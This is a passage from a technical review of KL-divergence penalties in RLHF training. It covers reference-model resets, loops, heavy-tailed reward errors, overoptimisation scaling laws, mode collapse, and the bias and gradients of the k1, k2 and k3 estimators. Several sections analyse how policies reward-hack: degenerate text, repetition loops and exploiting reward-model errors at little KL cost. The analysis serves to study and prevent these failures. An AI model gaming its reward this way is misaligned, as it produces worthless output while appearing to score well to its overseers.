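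Other recipes reset the reference on a schedule. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards short answers, and a policy that changes too fast under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The method copies the policy into the reference every fixed number of steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves in total. Zhang (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, also updates the reference repeatedly. The recipe as a whole improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6 percentage points over DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.

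Resetting the reference model to the current policy lets drift accumulate. If each stage of training reaches its optimum, the first stage ends at π₁, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The second stage uses π₁ as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so π₂ is proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β). After i stages, the policy is the same as after a single stage with a coefficient of β/i, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

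In the earlier example, where gibberish scored 8 points higher than a fluent answer, the fluent answer is still about 10³⁰ times more likely than the gibberish after one stage of training at β = 0.1. After a second stage, the gibberish is 22,000 times more likely.

The training log may not show how far the policy has moved from the original model, because the logged KL restarts from zero at each reset. If rewards on the original model's text are normally distributed, the KL from that model grows with the square of the number of stages. Five stages that each log 2 nats therefore leave the policy 50 nats from the original model, although the logged values add up to only 10. Anyone who uses resets should keep the original model and continue measuring the KL from it. Reading samples before each reset is also worthwhile, because any bad habits the policy has by then become part of the new reference,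 and the penalty no longer discourages them.

Resets can still work better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate, larger reward model as the judge. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the comparison summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% of the time with resets. Resets gave clear gains for two other models and none for a fourth. Lowering β did not reproduce the improvement, even though the two methods have the same optimum.

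They argue that long training within each stage leads the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in its weights hardly affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. On a broader set of instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models, slightly worse for the middle one and clearly worse for the largest (49.2% with resets, 52.8% with a fixed reference).

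*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) combined a moving reference with a reward model retrained between stages. Tuning β improved ordinary PPO, but it still performed worse than this method. Together, these experiments suggest that resets help when they also make the reward more reliable on the policy's current text, and that relaxing the penalty alone helps less.

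### Loops are cheap

Even with a well-chosen β and a correctly measured KL, the penalty does not rule out several kinds of failure, the simplest of which is repetition. Suppose the reference model gives each token in an established loop a probability of 0.95. A policy that continues the loop with near certainty has a KL of about −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats, per token. Over a 200-token loop, this adds up to about 10 nats, which reduces the reward by half a point at β = 0.05. By comparison, if the policy always wrote one particular piece of gibberish to which the reference gave an average log-probability of −4 per token, the KL over 200 tokens would be 800 nats, reducing the reward by 40 points.

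A probability of 0.95 is plausible. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gave a language model a passage that repeated one sentence many times. The probability of each repeated token rose quickly, then levelled off where the next repetition was almost certain. At a probability of 0.999, a loop of 8,000 tokens would add only 8 nats of KL.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found the same growing confidence in reasoning models and reproduced it in a small synthetic task where one training example in a thousand was an endless loop. These examples hardly changed how the model began its responses, but once a response had looped, the model became much more likely to continue the loop. A response therefore incurs most of the KL penalty when it enters a loop and very little while it stays there.

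Training still favours repetition only if the reward tolerates it. After Liu and colleagues added instruction-following tasks, response length suddenly jumped, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to produce the end-of-text token. At their β of 0.0001, even 8,000 tokens at a probability of 0.95 would incur a KL penalty of just 0.04 points. They then penalised responses that did not end properly, which reduced response length modestly. Such a direct penalty, or a check for repeated phrases, is better here than a larger β, which would also hold back useful changes.

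Loops may be one case of a wider problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained to predict people can't rule out simple behaviours in situations it hasn't seen, even if people would never behave that way. The model therefore gives those behaviours some probability, which a policy can then amplify.

The proof concerns an idealised predictor that averages over all computable models and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any of these models can be given an extra instruction to start maximising reward after some event that has never happened before. If the instruction takes n bits, the altered model starts with at least 2⁻ⁿ of the original's weight, and it keeps that ratio until the event because both models make identical predictions up to then. A policy can therefore switch to maximising reward after the event with a total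 KL divergence of only about n bits, however long it continues. If n is 30, that is about 21 nats. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Real language models are not ideal predictors, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the open model Mixtral as the reference. Mixtral rarely gives simple behaviour a very low probability, and the trained policy did exploit this. They judged the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using a reference model that asks for help when it is uncertain, but this would need approximations that don't yet exist.

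### A low total can hide ruined tokens

Very different texts can have the same total divergence. Suppose that at some position the reference gives a word in the wrong language a probability of 0.001, and the policy raises it to 0.5. The KL at that position is 2.76 nats. Five such positions in a 1,000-token response add up to 13.8 nats, or 0.014 nats per token. A slight and harmless change of style throughout the response could easily have a higher total KL.

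In a response of that length, the *Pixelis* band of 0.10 to 0.20 nats per token would allow 36 to 72 such positions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out more generally that small, well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, and that changes unrelated to the reward can use up KL without achieving anything.

Averaging over prompts hides failures in the same way. A policy that writes gibberish with a KL of 150 nats on 1% of prompts, and matches the reference on the rest, has an average KL of 1.5 nats. Raising β is a crude fix for either problem. It takes almost no extra work to record the largest per-token log-ratios along with the average and to read the passages where they occur.

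### When reward errors have heavy tails

A policy may also behave normally nearly all the time but occasionally produce a response that receives an enormous, mistaken reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty fails to prevent this. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases.

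A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount at almost no KL cost. It makes responses that score above t occur with probability c/t, which adds roughly c points to the average, and leaves everything else in proportion. The cost is approximately

KL ≈ (c/t) log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

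where P(U > t) is the reference model's probability of scoring above t. As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows too slowly to make up for this, and the cost falls toward zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows about as fast as t, and the cost settles at c nats. The table shows the exact cost for c = 1.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if P(U > t) = t⁻³ | KL if P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
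|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

If the true value V has a light tail, a policy whose KL is close to zero must have nearly the same average V as the reference. So the reward can grow without limit while the text is no better than before training. Adjusting β to hold the KL at a target doesn't help, because the policy can get the mistaken reward with almost no KL. However, Kwa and colleagues also proved that lowering β makes the true value of the best policy as high as one likes if the errors have a light tail and are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

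The heavy-tail theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely in practice that reward and KL would both grow. They examined two open reward models, mostly by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written responses, and the scores looked consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards and found nothing dangerous. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise KL by 13.35 nats and reward by only about 0.02 points. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the models are small by current standards.

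A bounded reward removes the problem, and a checker that returns 0 or 1 is already bounded. Limiting a learned reward to a fixed range also works, though it can discard real information. For example, a stock-trading system with limited rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. For most RLHF runs, losing this information seems acceptable, since extreme scores from a reward model are more likely to be errors than signs of an exceptionally good answer.

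### More than early stopping?

Light tails do not prevent ordinary overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and they trained policies against smaller reward models that had learned from its preferences. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the score from the large model followed

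R = d (a − b log d)

This rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. If a/b is 3, for example, the peak is at a KL of about 55 nats. If a better reward model raises a/b to 3.5, the peak moves to about 148 nats.

Most of their runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the large model's score still depended only on the policy's KL from the starting policy, across several values of β. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve. It also raised the small reward model's score at any given KL without a matching gain in real quality, so the gap between the two widened.

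Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They used PPO, whose clipping already restrains the policy indirectly. If the result held everywhere, there would be little reason to run a reference model, because stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment would work as well.

In their instruction-following experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, with or without a penalty. They used a simplified form of GRPO that makes one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. They then used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the resulting responses with reference responses.

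| Model size (parameters) | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Runs with the KL penalty outperformed runs without it by 4 to 9 percentage points, even though both used early stopping. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty can do more than end a run sooner. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues tuned β and the unpenalised runs had no equivalent setting. Their own method, gradient regularisation, did better still. It uses no reference model and penalises steep slopes in the objective, where they expect the reward to be less accurate.

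How much the penalty helps depends on how easy the reward is to fool. In another experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics, and a language model of the same size judged its answers. The judge was easy to fool even though it saw the correct answers. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a KL penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. With rule-based rewards, the penalty made almost no difference at this size, but it lowered the accuracy of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 52.1% to 44.2%.

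*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a KL limit a last-resort hedge, because the policy still maximises the same faulty reward over a smaller range. Better preference data addresses the faults in the reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law that relates performance to both the KL budget and the amount of preference data, and it fits their experiments closely. They reweighted or selected responses from a reference model instead of using reinforcement learning, so their results do not show whether a KL penalty works better than early stopping.

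### Fluent but uniform text

A policy can avoid all of these failures and still write much the same thing every time. Korbak and colleagues had traced this collapse to training without a penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that the best policy under the penalised objective is often collapsed too. As in the comparison of a fluent answer with gibberish, that policy's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β).

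Small differences in reward therefore become large differences in probability when β is small. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 makes one response about 22,000 times more likely relative to another than it was under the reference model. If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers to a mathematics problem, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model used one correct solution method 99 times as often as another, that method will still be 99 times as common after ideal training at any value of β, so lowering β to encourage exploration doesn't increase the rarer method's relative frequency.

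GX-Chen and colleagues address this by changing the reward. Two responses are equally likely under π* when r(y) + β log π_ref(y) is the same for both. The method picks a good response that is likely under the reference, then raises the rewards of other good responses until their sums equal that response's sum. In the 99-to-1 example at β = 0.05, the rarer solution needs an extra 0.05 × log 99, or about 0.23 points. They tested the method on language models and on a model that designs molecules, and reported more variety with no loss of quality.

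*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds fault with the objective but changes it differently. It attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It divides each reward by the policy's current probability of reaching that outcome, so that rare successes count for more, and keeps the KL term only to hold the policy near its reference.

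Researchers agree less about which direction of KL to use. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that reasoning RL often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. They argue that researchers have concentrated on reverse KL and neglected other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues found that simply replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does not ensure varied answers, because the new objective can also favour a single kind of answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead uses forward KL as an approximate measure of the policy's distance from a target distribution built from the rewards. This can preserve variety if the target is varied, so the choice of target matters at least as much as the choice of divergence.

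## Estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens

Every penalty and controller described so far needs a value for KL(π‖π_ref), but computing it exactly means summing over all possible responses, and there are far too many. With GPT-2's vocabulary, Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task has about 10¹¹³ possible 24-token continuations. Without a length limit, the sum has infinitely many terms. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the problem is hard even for some much simpler models of language.

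Training code averages the log-ratio, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), over the rollouts it already has. This mean approaches the true KL divergence as the number of rollouts grows.

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one sample, and its standard deviation measures how far off it typically is.

### Three formulas

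Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three formulas that are now standard in RLHF code. For a sampled token x, let r = π_ref(x)/π(x), where both models have read the same preceding text. Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio itself. It is positive when the policy gives the token more probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives less. k2 squares the log-ratio, so it is never negative and grows with a change in either direction.

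k3 is k1 plus the term r − 1. The average of r over the policy's tokens is

Σ π(x) · π_ref(x)/π(x) = Σ π_ref(x) = 1

so r − 1 averages zero, and adding it leaves the mean of k1 unchanged. It also cancels some of the noise. When the policy draws a token whose probability it has lowered, k1 is negative and r − 1 is positive. Statisticians call such a term a control variate.

k3 can't be negative because the curve log r lies on or below its tangent at r = 1, which is the line r − 1. k3 is the gap between the line and the curve, and it is zero only where the two models agree on the token.

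Adding any multiple λ(r − 1) would also leave the mean unchanged. Schulman used λ = 1 because it guarantees the result is never negative, and because the λ with the lowest variance is hard to calculate. Amini and colleagues' formulas give that λ as the sum of the forward and reverse KL divided by the variance of r, so calculating it exactly would require already knowing the KL that the code estimates.

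To estimate the KL divergence for a whole response, code usually applies the estimator to each token and adds up the results. With k1, the sum equals the log-ratio of the whole response. With k3, the sum differs from the result of applying the formula once to the whole response's ratio. Both ways of computing k3 are unbiased, but using the whole response's ratio can be much noisier.

### A two-token example

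Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B.

| Token | π | π_ref | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Average over π | | | 1 | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.226 |

The true KL is 0.226 nats. k1 and k3 both average exactly this, although no single draw gives that value with either estimator. k2 averages 0.170, which is 25% too low. With λ = 0.54, the best value here, the estimate would be 0.226 for both tokens and so have no noise, but this exact cancellation is special to a vocabulary of two.

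### When a negative estimate is harmless

One draw in ten from this policy is a B, which gives a k1 of −1.386. These negative values are expected, and they bring the average down from 0.405 to the correct 0.226. The mean of four draws is negative whenever at least one is a B, which happens 34% of the time. With 100 draws, the chance of a negative mean is about 1 in 9,000.

The logged mean of k1 is most likely to be negative early in training, when the policy has barely moved. For two similar distributions, the standard deviation of k1 is roughly √(2 KL), which is much larger than the KL itself when the KL is small. At 0.005 nats per token, the standard deviation is 0.1, or 20 times the true value. Averaging over about 8/KL tokens is needed to put the mean two standard errors above zero. That is about 1,600 tokens at 0.005 nats per token and 80,000 at 0.0001.

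A slightly negative mean k1 in the first few updates therefore usually means only that the batch is too small to measure such a small divergence. A mean that is several standard errors below zero, or that stays negative batch after batch, suggests a systematic fault such as truncated sampling, because noise would average out. Tokens in the same response are correlated, so calculating the standard error from response totals is safer than calculating it from individual tokens.

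k3 is never negative for any token, whichever distribution the token was sampled from. Switching to logging k3 therefore removes the negative numbers, but it can also hide a fault in how the tokens were sampled.

### How noisy each formula is

Schulman tested the formulas on two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, using ten million samples. The first two rows below show his results. The last two rows, which are not in his post, follow from the same setup with the distributions further apart. The table gives each formula's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

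| True KL | Bias of k2 | SD of k1 | SD of k2 | SD of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.002 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 20 |

k1 and k3 have no bias in any row. At a KL of 0.005, measuring the divergence to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At 0.5 the numbers are 400 and about 290, so most of the advantage has gone.

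The bias of k2 is tiny in the first row because its average is a measure of distance between distributions that matches KL to second order when the two distributions are close. When they are further apart, the average of k2 differs more from KL. The bias is positive for the bell curves and negative in the two-token example, so no fixed correction would work.

k3 is the better estimator for small divergences, but not in general. Schulman wrote that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator" based on the first two rows. If the centres of the curves are m apart, the KL is m²/2, the variance of k1 is m², and the variance of k3 is exp(m²) − 1 − m². The variance of k3 therefore exceeds that of k1 once the KL passes about 0.63 nats, and it grows exponentially as the KL increases further.

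The divergence at a single token is usually far below 0.63 nats, so k3 is a sensible choice for logging per-token KL, but the divergence of a whole response is often well above that figure.

### Where k3 breaks down

The problem comes from tokens that have become very unlikely under the policy but are still likely under the reference. Suppose the policy now gives B a probability of one in a million, while the reference gives it 0.3.

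| Token | π | π_ref | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999999 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.057 |
| B | 0.000001 | 0.3 | −12.6 | 299,986 |

The true KL is 0.357. k1 gives almost exactly this on every draw of A, and missing B makes practically no difference. k3 gives 0.057 on every draw of A, about a sixth of the true KL, and the rest comes from B, which is drawn about once in a million tokens. A batch of 10,000 tokens has a 99% chance of containing no B, in which case k3 averages 0.057. If the batch contains one B, the average is about 30. k3 is still unbiased, but no batch of realistic size gives an estimate close to the true KL.

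Policies become nearly certain of some tokens during reinforcement learning, so this can happen in an ordinary run. The logged k3 values would then mostly be too low, with occasional huge spikes.

Implementations commonly limit the log-ratio to a fixed range before computing k3, to prevent numerical overflow, as *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) describes. With a limit of 5, the value for B would be 142 instead of 299,986. That removes the spike, but it also removes the rare large values that make the average correct, so the estimate would stay near 0.057 however many tokens the code averaged. (The limit also affects the gradient when k3 is part of the loss.)

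Amini and colleagues saw the same breakdown in a real model, a GPT-2 model they trained to write positive film reviews. They measured its divergence from the original model with 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. Each estimate below uses one response per prompt, pooled across prompts.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| r − 1 with the best λ | 6.76 | 0.16 |
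| k3 (λ = 1) | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 |

k3 was about 16 times as noisy as k1, and even the best λ brought no visible improvement. The responses responsible were typically negative reviews, which the trained model hardly ever wrote but the original found quite likely. Amini and colleagues attributed the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing r. Rare responses missing from the sample would lower it in the same way.

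They applied k3 to the ratio of the whole response, which is the product of all the token ratios. The result is therefore a good reason not to use k3 on whole responses, but it isn't evidence against using it per token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which has to work with whole sequences, uses k2 rather than k3, partly because k3 exponentiates the log-ratio. According to *Different KL Estimators and their correctness for Reinforcement Learning*, the developers of the coding model Composer 2 chose k1 over k3 because r can become so large.

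### Summing over the vocabulary

The last row of that table is Amini and colleagues' own method. Schulman's three formulas use only the probabilities of the token that the policy drew. But both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the code can calculate the exact divergence at each position and add these values along the response. In the earlier example about hot soup, k1 is +0.51 if the policy draws "and" and −0.41 if it draws "but", while the exact divergence is 0.09 in either case.

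Rao–Blackwellisation replaces a random quantity with its average, given what is already known. This leaves the mean unchanged and can't increase the variance. The resulting KL estimate is never negative, since each position contributes an exact KL divergence. It still varies between responses because the divergence at each position depends on the tokens sampled before it.

This remaining variation keeps the gain modest. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, which is about what doubling the number of responses would do.

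The effect on training was clearer. Over five runs, models trained with sampled log-ratios varied widely in both reward and KL, while those trained with the full sum consistently reached high rewards at a reasonable KL. Amini and colleagues then trained 18 models with each method, using β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on reward and KL together, 76% were trained with the full sum, as were 95% of those with a KL below 5. The experiments used one task and a small model, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

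The full sum adds little computing time, because producing the probabilities already takes more work. Its main drawback is memory use. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, note that the code has to store a score for every vocabulary entry from both models at every position, and that modern vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 entries. For one response of 8,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 130,000, these scores take about 8.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while the sampled tokens' log-probabilities alone take 64 kilobytes. If the KL is only logged, the code can process a few positions at a time and discard the scores, but this is harder when it has to differentiate the result.

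### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

A compromise is to sum exactly over the k most likely tokens and approximate the rest. The code uses k only to compute the KL, and the policy still samples from its full distribution.

The remaining tokens can't be ignored. In the soup example, the exact KL is 0.091 nats. Summing over only "and" and "but" gives 0.174, almost twice as much, because the other three tokens contribute −0.084. Treating those three as one token, with probability 0.30 under the policy and 0.40 under the reference, gives 0.088. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this grouped estimate never exceeds the true KL, and that the shortfall is the policy's probability of the tail times the KL divergence within the tail.

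Most tests of this approach come from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that the teacher's 16 most likely tokens held most of the probability and took only 144 mebibytes per batch to store. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), dropping the lumped tail made results worse, even though the tail added little to the total KL.

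Zhang and Ba estimate the contribution of the tail, the tokens outside the top k, without bias. They draw one extra token from the tail, compute its log-ratio and multiply it by the tail's total probability. With k = 0 the method is ordinary sampling, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it computes the exact sum.

They used k = 32 to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Replacing k3 with this estimator raised the average score from 34.8% to 36.4% when the penalty used reverse KL, and to 42.3% when it used forward KL. The large gain therefore depends on both the direction of the penalty and more accurate estimation. With forward KL, leaving out the tail at this k lowered the score only slightly, to 42.2%.

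### The tokens must come from the policy

All of these results assume that the policy, π, generated the tokens. The PyTorch manual page for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function that computes k3, states that the estimate is unbiased only under this condition. For tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative but does not estimate the KL in either direction.

The original two-token example shows how large the error can be. Only the sampler changes between the rows below. The true KL is 0.226 in every row, and the code always computes r from the same π and π_ref.

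| Sampler μ | Probability of A and B | Mean k1 | Mean k2 | Mean k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| The policy at temperature 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.042 | 0.302 | 0.458 |
| Only the likeliest token | 1, 0 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |

At temperature 2, k1 has a negative mean that more data would not correct, and k3 is twice the true value. Sampling only the most likely token instead raises k1 and lowers k3. The two estimators differ by r − 1, so they agree on average only when r averages 1, as it does for tokens sampled from the policy. A lasting gap between them in a training log therefore suggests that the tokens were not sampled from the policy's own distribution, though the rare tokens described above can also cause a gap.

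The full-vocabulary sum would give 0.226 in all three rows because it doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws next. Over a longer response, however, each sum is still conditioned on the earlier tokens the sampler drew, so the estimate leaves out any divergence that follows an opening the sampler never produces.

PPO's repeated updates on one batch also cause a mismatch. The standard correction is to multiply each token's estimate by the importance ratio, π(x)/μ(x). At temperature 2, this weight is 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, and the weighted mean of k1 is again 0.75 × 1.2 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.226.

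Correcting the KL of a whole response requires multiplying its tokens' weights, and the product can become extreme. For example, if each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues point out that this makes the exact correction very noisy for long responses, so in practice code uses token-level weights or, as in GRPO, leaves the KL term unweighted. Weights cannot correct for tokens that truncation has removed, because the sampler never draws them.

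## Putting the estimate in the reward or in the loss

Training code can subtract β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reward as a fixed number, as PPO usually does with k1, or add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with k3. The choice matters even though k1 and k3 both have the correct average. An update depends on how the penalty changes with the policy's weights, and an estimator with the correct average can still push those weights in the wrong direction.

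### The two parts of the gradient

The gradient, written ∇, gives the effect of a small change in each of the policy's weights. If k(y) is an unbiased estimate computed from a sampled response y, then

KL = Σ π(y) k(y)

The weights appear twice in this formula. They determine π(y), which sets how often each response comes up, and they also enter k(y), which compares π with π_ref. The product rule gives one term for each, and because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), both terms are averages over the policy's own samples:

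∇KL = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇log π(y)]

E[∇k(y)] is the pathwise part, the effect of changing the estimate for a given response. E[k(y) ∇log π(y)] is the score-function part, the effect of changing which responses the policy generates. Rewards enter the update through a term like the score-function part, with the reward in place of k(y).

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the pathwise part of the KL gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed data. Putting it in the reward gives only the score-function part, because the code treats rewards as constants. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out that several open-source projects and papers differentiate the estimate and so omit the score-function part.

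Differentiating the estimate drops the score-function part of the gradient only when the samples come from the model being trained. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that forward KL uses samples from a fixed distribution, so its gradient has no score-function part, and differentiating k1 or k3 gives the right gradient on average. Supervised training also uses samples from a fixed distribution, which may be why differentiating the estimate seemed safe.

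### Five placements compared

The earlier two-token example shows how much the placement matters. The policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of A. Then ∇log π is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, and the exact gradient of the KL is 0.161. Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive gradient lowers the probability of A, which is correct here.

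| Estimate and placement | Gradient if the policy draws A | Gradient if it draws B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 0.041 | 1.248 | 0.161 |
| k1 in loss | 0.100 | −0.900 | 0 |
| k2 in loss | 0.041 | 1.248 | 0.161 |
| k3 in reward | 0.007 | −1.452 | −0.139 |
| k3 in loss | 0.033 | 2.700 | 0.300 |

k1 in reward is correct because the part it leaves out is zero. The gradient of k1 is just ∇log π, since π_ref doesn't depend on the policy's weights, and its average is

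Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The negative values of k1 are essential here. B has a k1 of −1.386, so subtracting the penalty gives the policy a bonus for drawing B, which it now draws less often than the reference model does. Replacing negative values with zero, on the grounds that a KL divergence can't be negative, would cut the average gradient from 0.161 to 0.036.

The same identity makes k1 in loss useless. Its gradient doesn't involve the reference model. Each draw makes the drawn token a little less likely, whichever token it was, and these changes cancel on average, leaving only noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per draw in this example. When Tang and Munos tried to minimise the KL this way in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, the KL rose, probably because the policy drifted at random. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained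 a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with k1 in loss at β = 0.5, and the run was nearly indistinguishable from one with no penalty.

k3 in reward has the wrong sign in this example. B's k3 is 1.614, so the code charges the policy heavily for drawing B and makes it rarer still, although the reference gives it four times the policy's probability. With two tokens this happens whenever the policy is more certain than the reference, and reinforcement learning usually makes policies more certain. k2 in reward has the same fault, with an average gradient of −0.079. An estimate that is never negative makes a tidy log but a bad reward.

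k3 in loss pushes in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Its 0.300 and the −0.139 from k3 in reward add up to 0.161, as the two-part formula requires.

k2 reverses the usual pattern, since its value is biased but its gradient is correct. Differentiating ½(log r)² gives k1 ∇log π, which matches k1 in reward on every draw. Tang and Munos derived this, and Liu and colleagues recommend k2 in loss and k1 in reward as equally sound when the rollouts come from the current policy. Code can also get the same gradient by adding k1 × log π to the loss with k1 held constant. What matters is which numbers the code differentiates, and "in reward" and "in loss" are only shorthand for that.

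### What k3 in loss actually penalises

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r) ∇log π. The average of ∇log π is zero, which leaves

E[−r ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref(x) ∇log π(x) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

At each token, GRPO's penalty follows the gradient of the forward KL, not the reverse KL it is meant to estimate. This gradient comes entirely from the r − 1 term, the control variate, so scaling that term by λ scales the gradient too. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is half as strong, and at λ = 0 it disappears, although the estimate stays unbiased. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularising effect incidental and regard k3 in loss as a bug. Zhang instead treats the direction of the KL as a design choice and derives the correct loss for each direction.

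The two directions of KL hardly differ when the policy is near the reference. If the policy in the example had moved A only from 0.60 to 0.61, k3 in loss would give a gradient of 0.0100 and the exact reverse KL would give 0.00996. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, k3 in loss and the correct gradient also reached about the same reward at any given KL.

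Further away, the best policy changes. With a forward KL penalty it is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where r(y) is the reward again and c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the earlier example, this gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, instead of the 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 that reverse KL gives.

The difference is much larger for degenerate text. In the earlier example, gibberish earned 8 more points of reward than a fluent answer, but under a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.1, the fluent answer was still about 10³⁰ times more likely. If those are the only two responses, the best policy under a forward KL penalty with the same β writes gibberish about 99% of the time, however improbable gibberish is under the reference model. The fluent answer's probability is only about β divided by the reward gap, or 0.1/8.

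This calculation treats the whole response as a single choice. Putting k3 in the loss applies the forward KL to each token of text the policy wrote. Tang and Munos show that the resulting update isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The policy would also have to sample the gibberish before training could reinforce it. The 99% shows how badly forward KL can fail as a guard, but for these reasons it isn't a prediction for GRPO.

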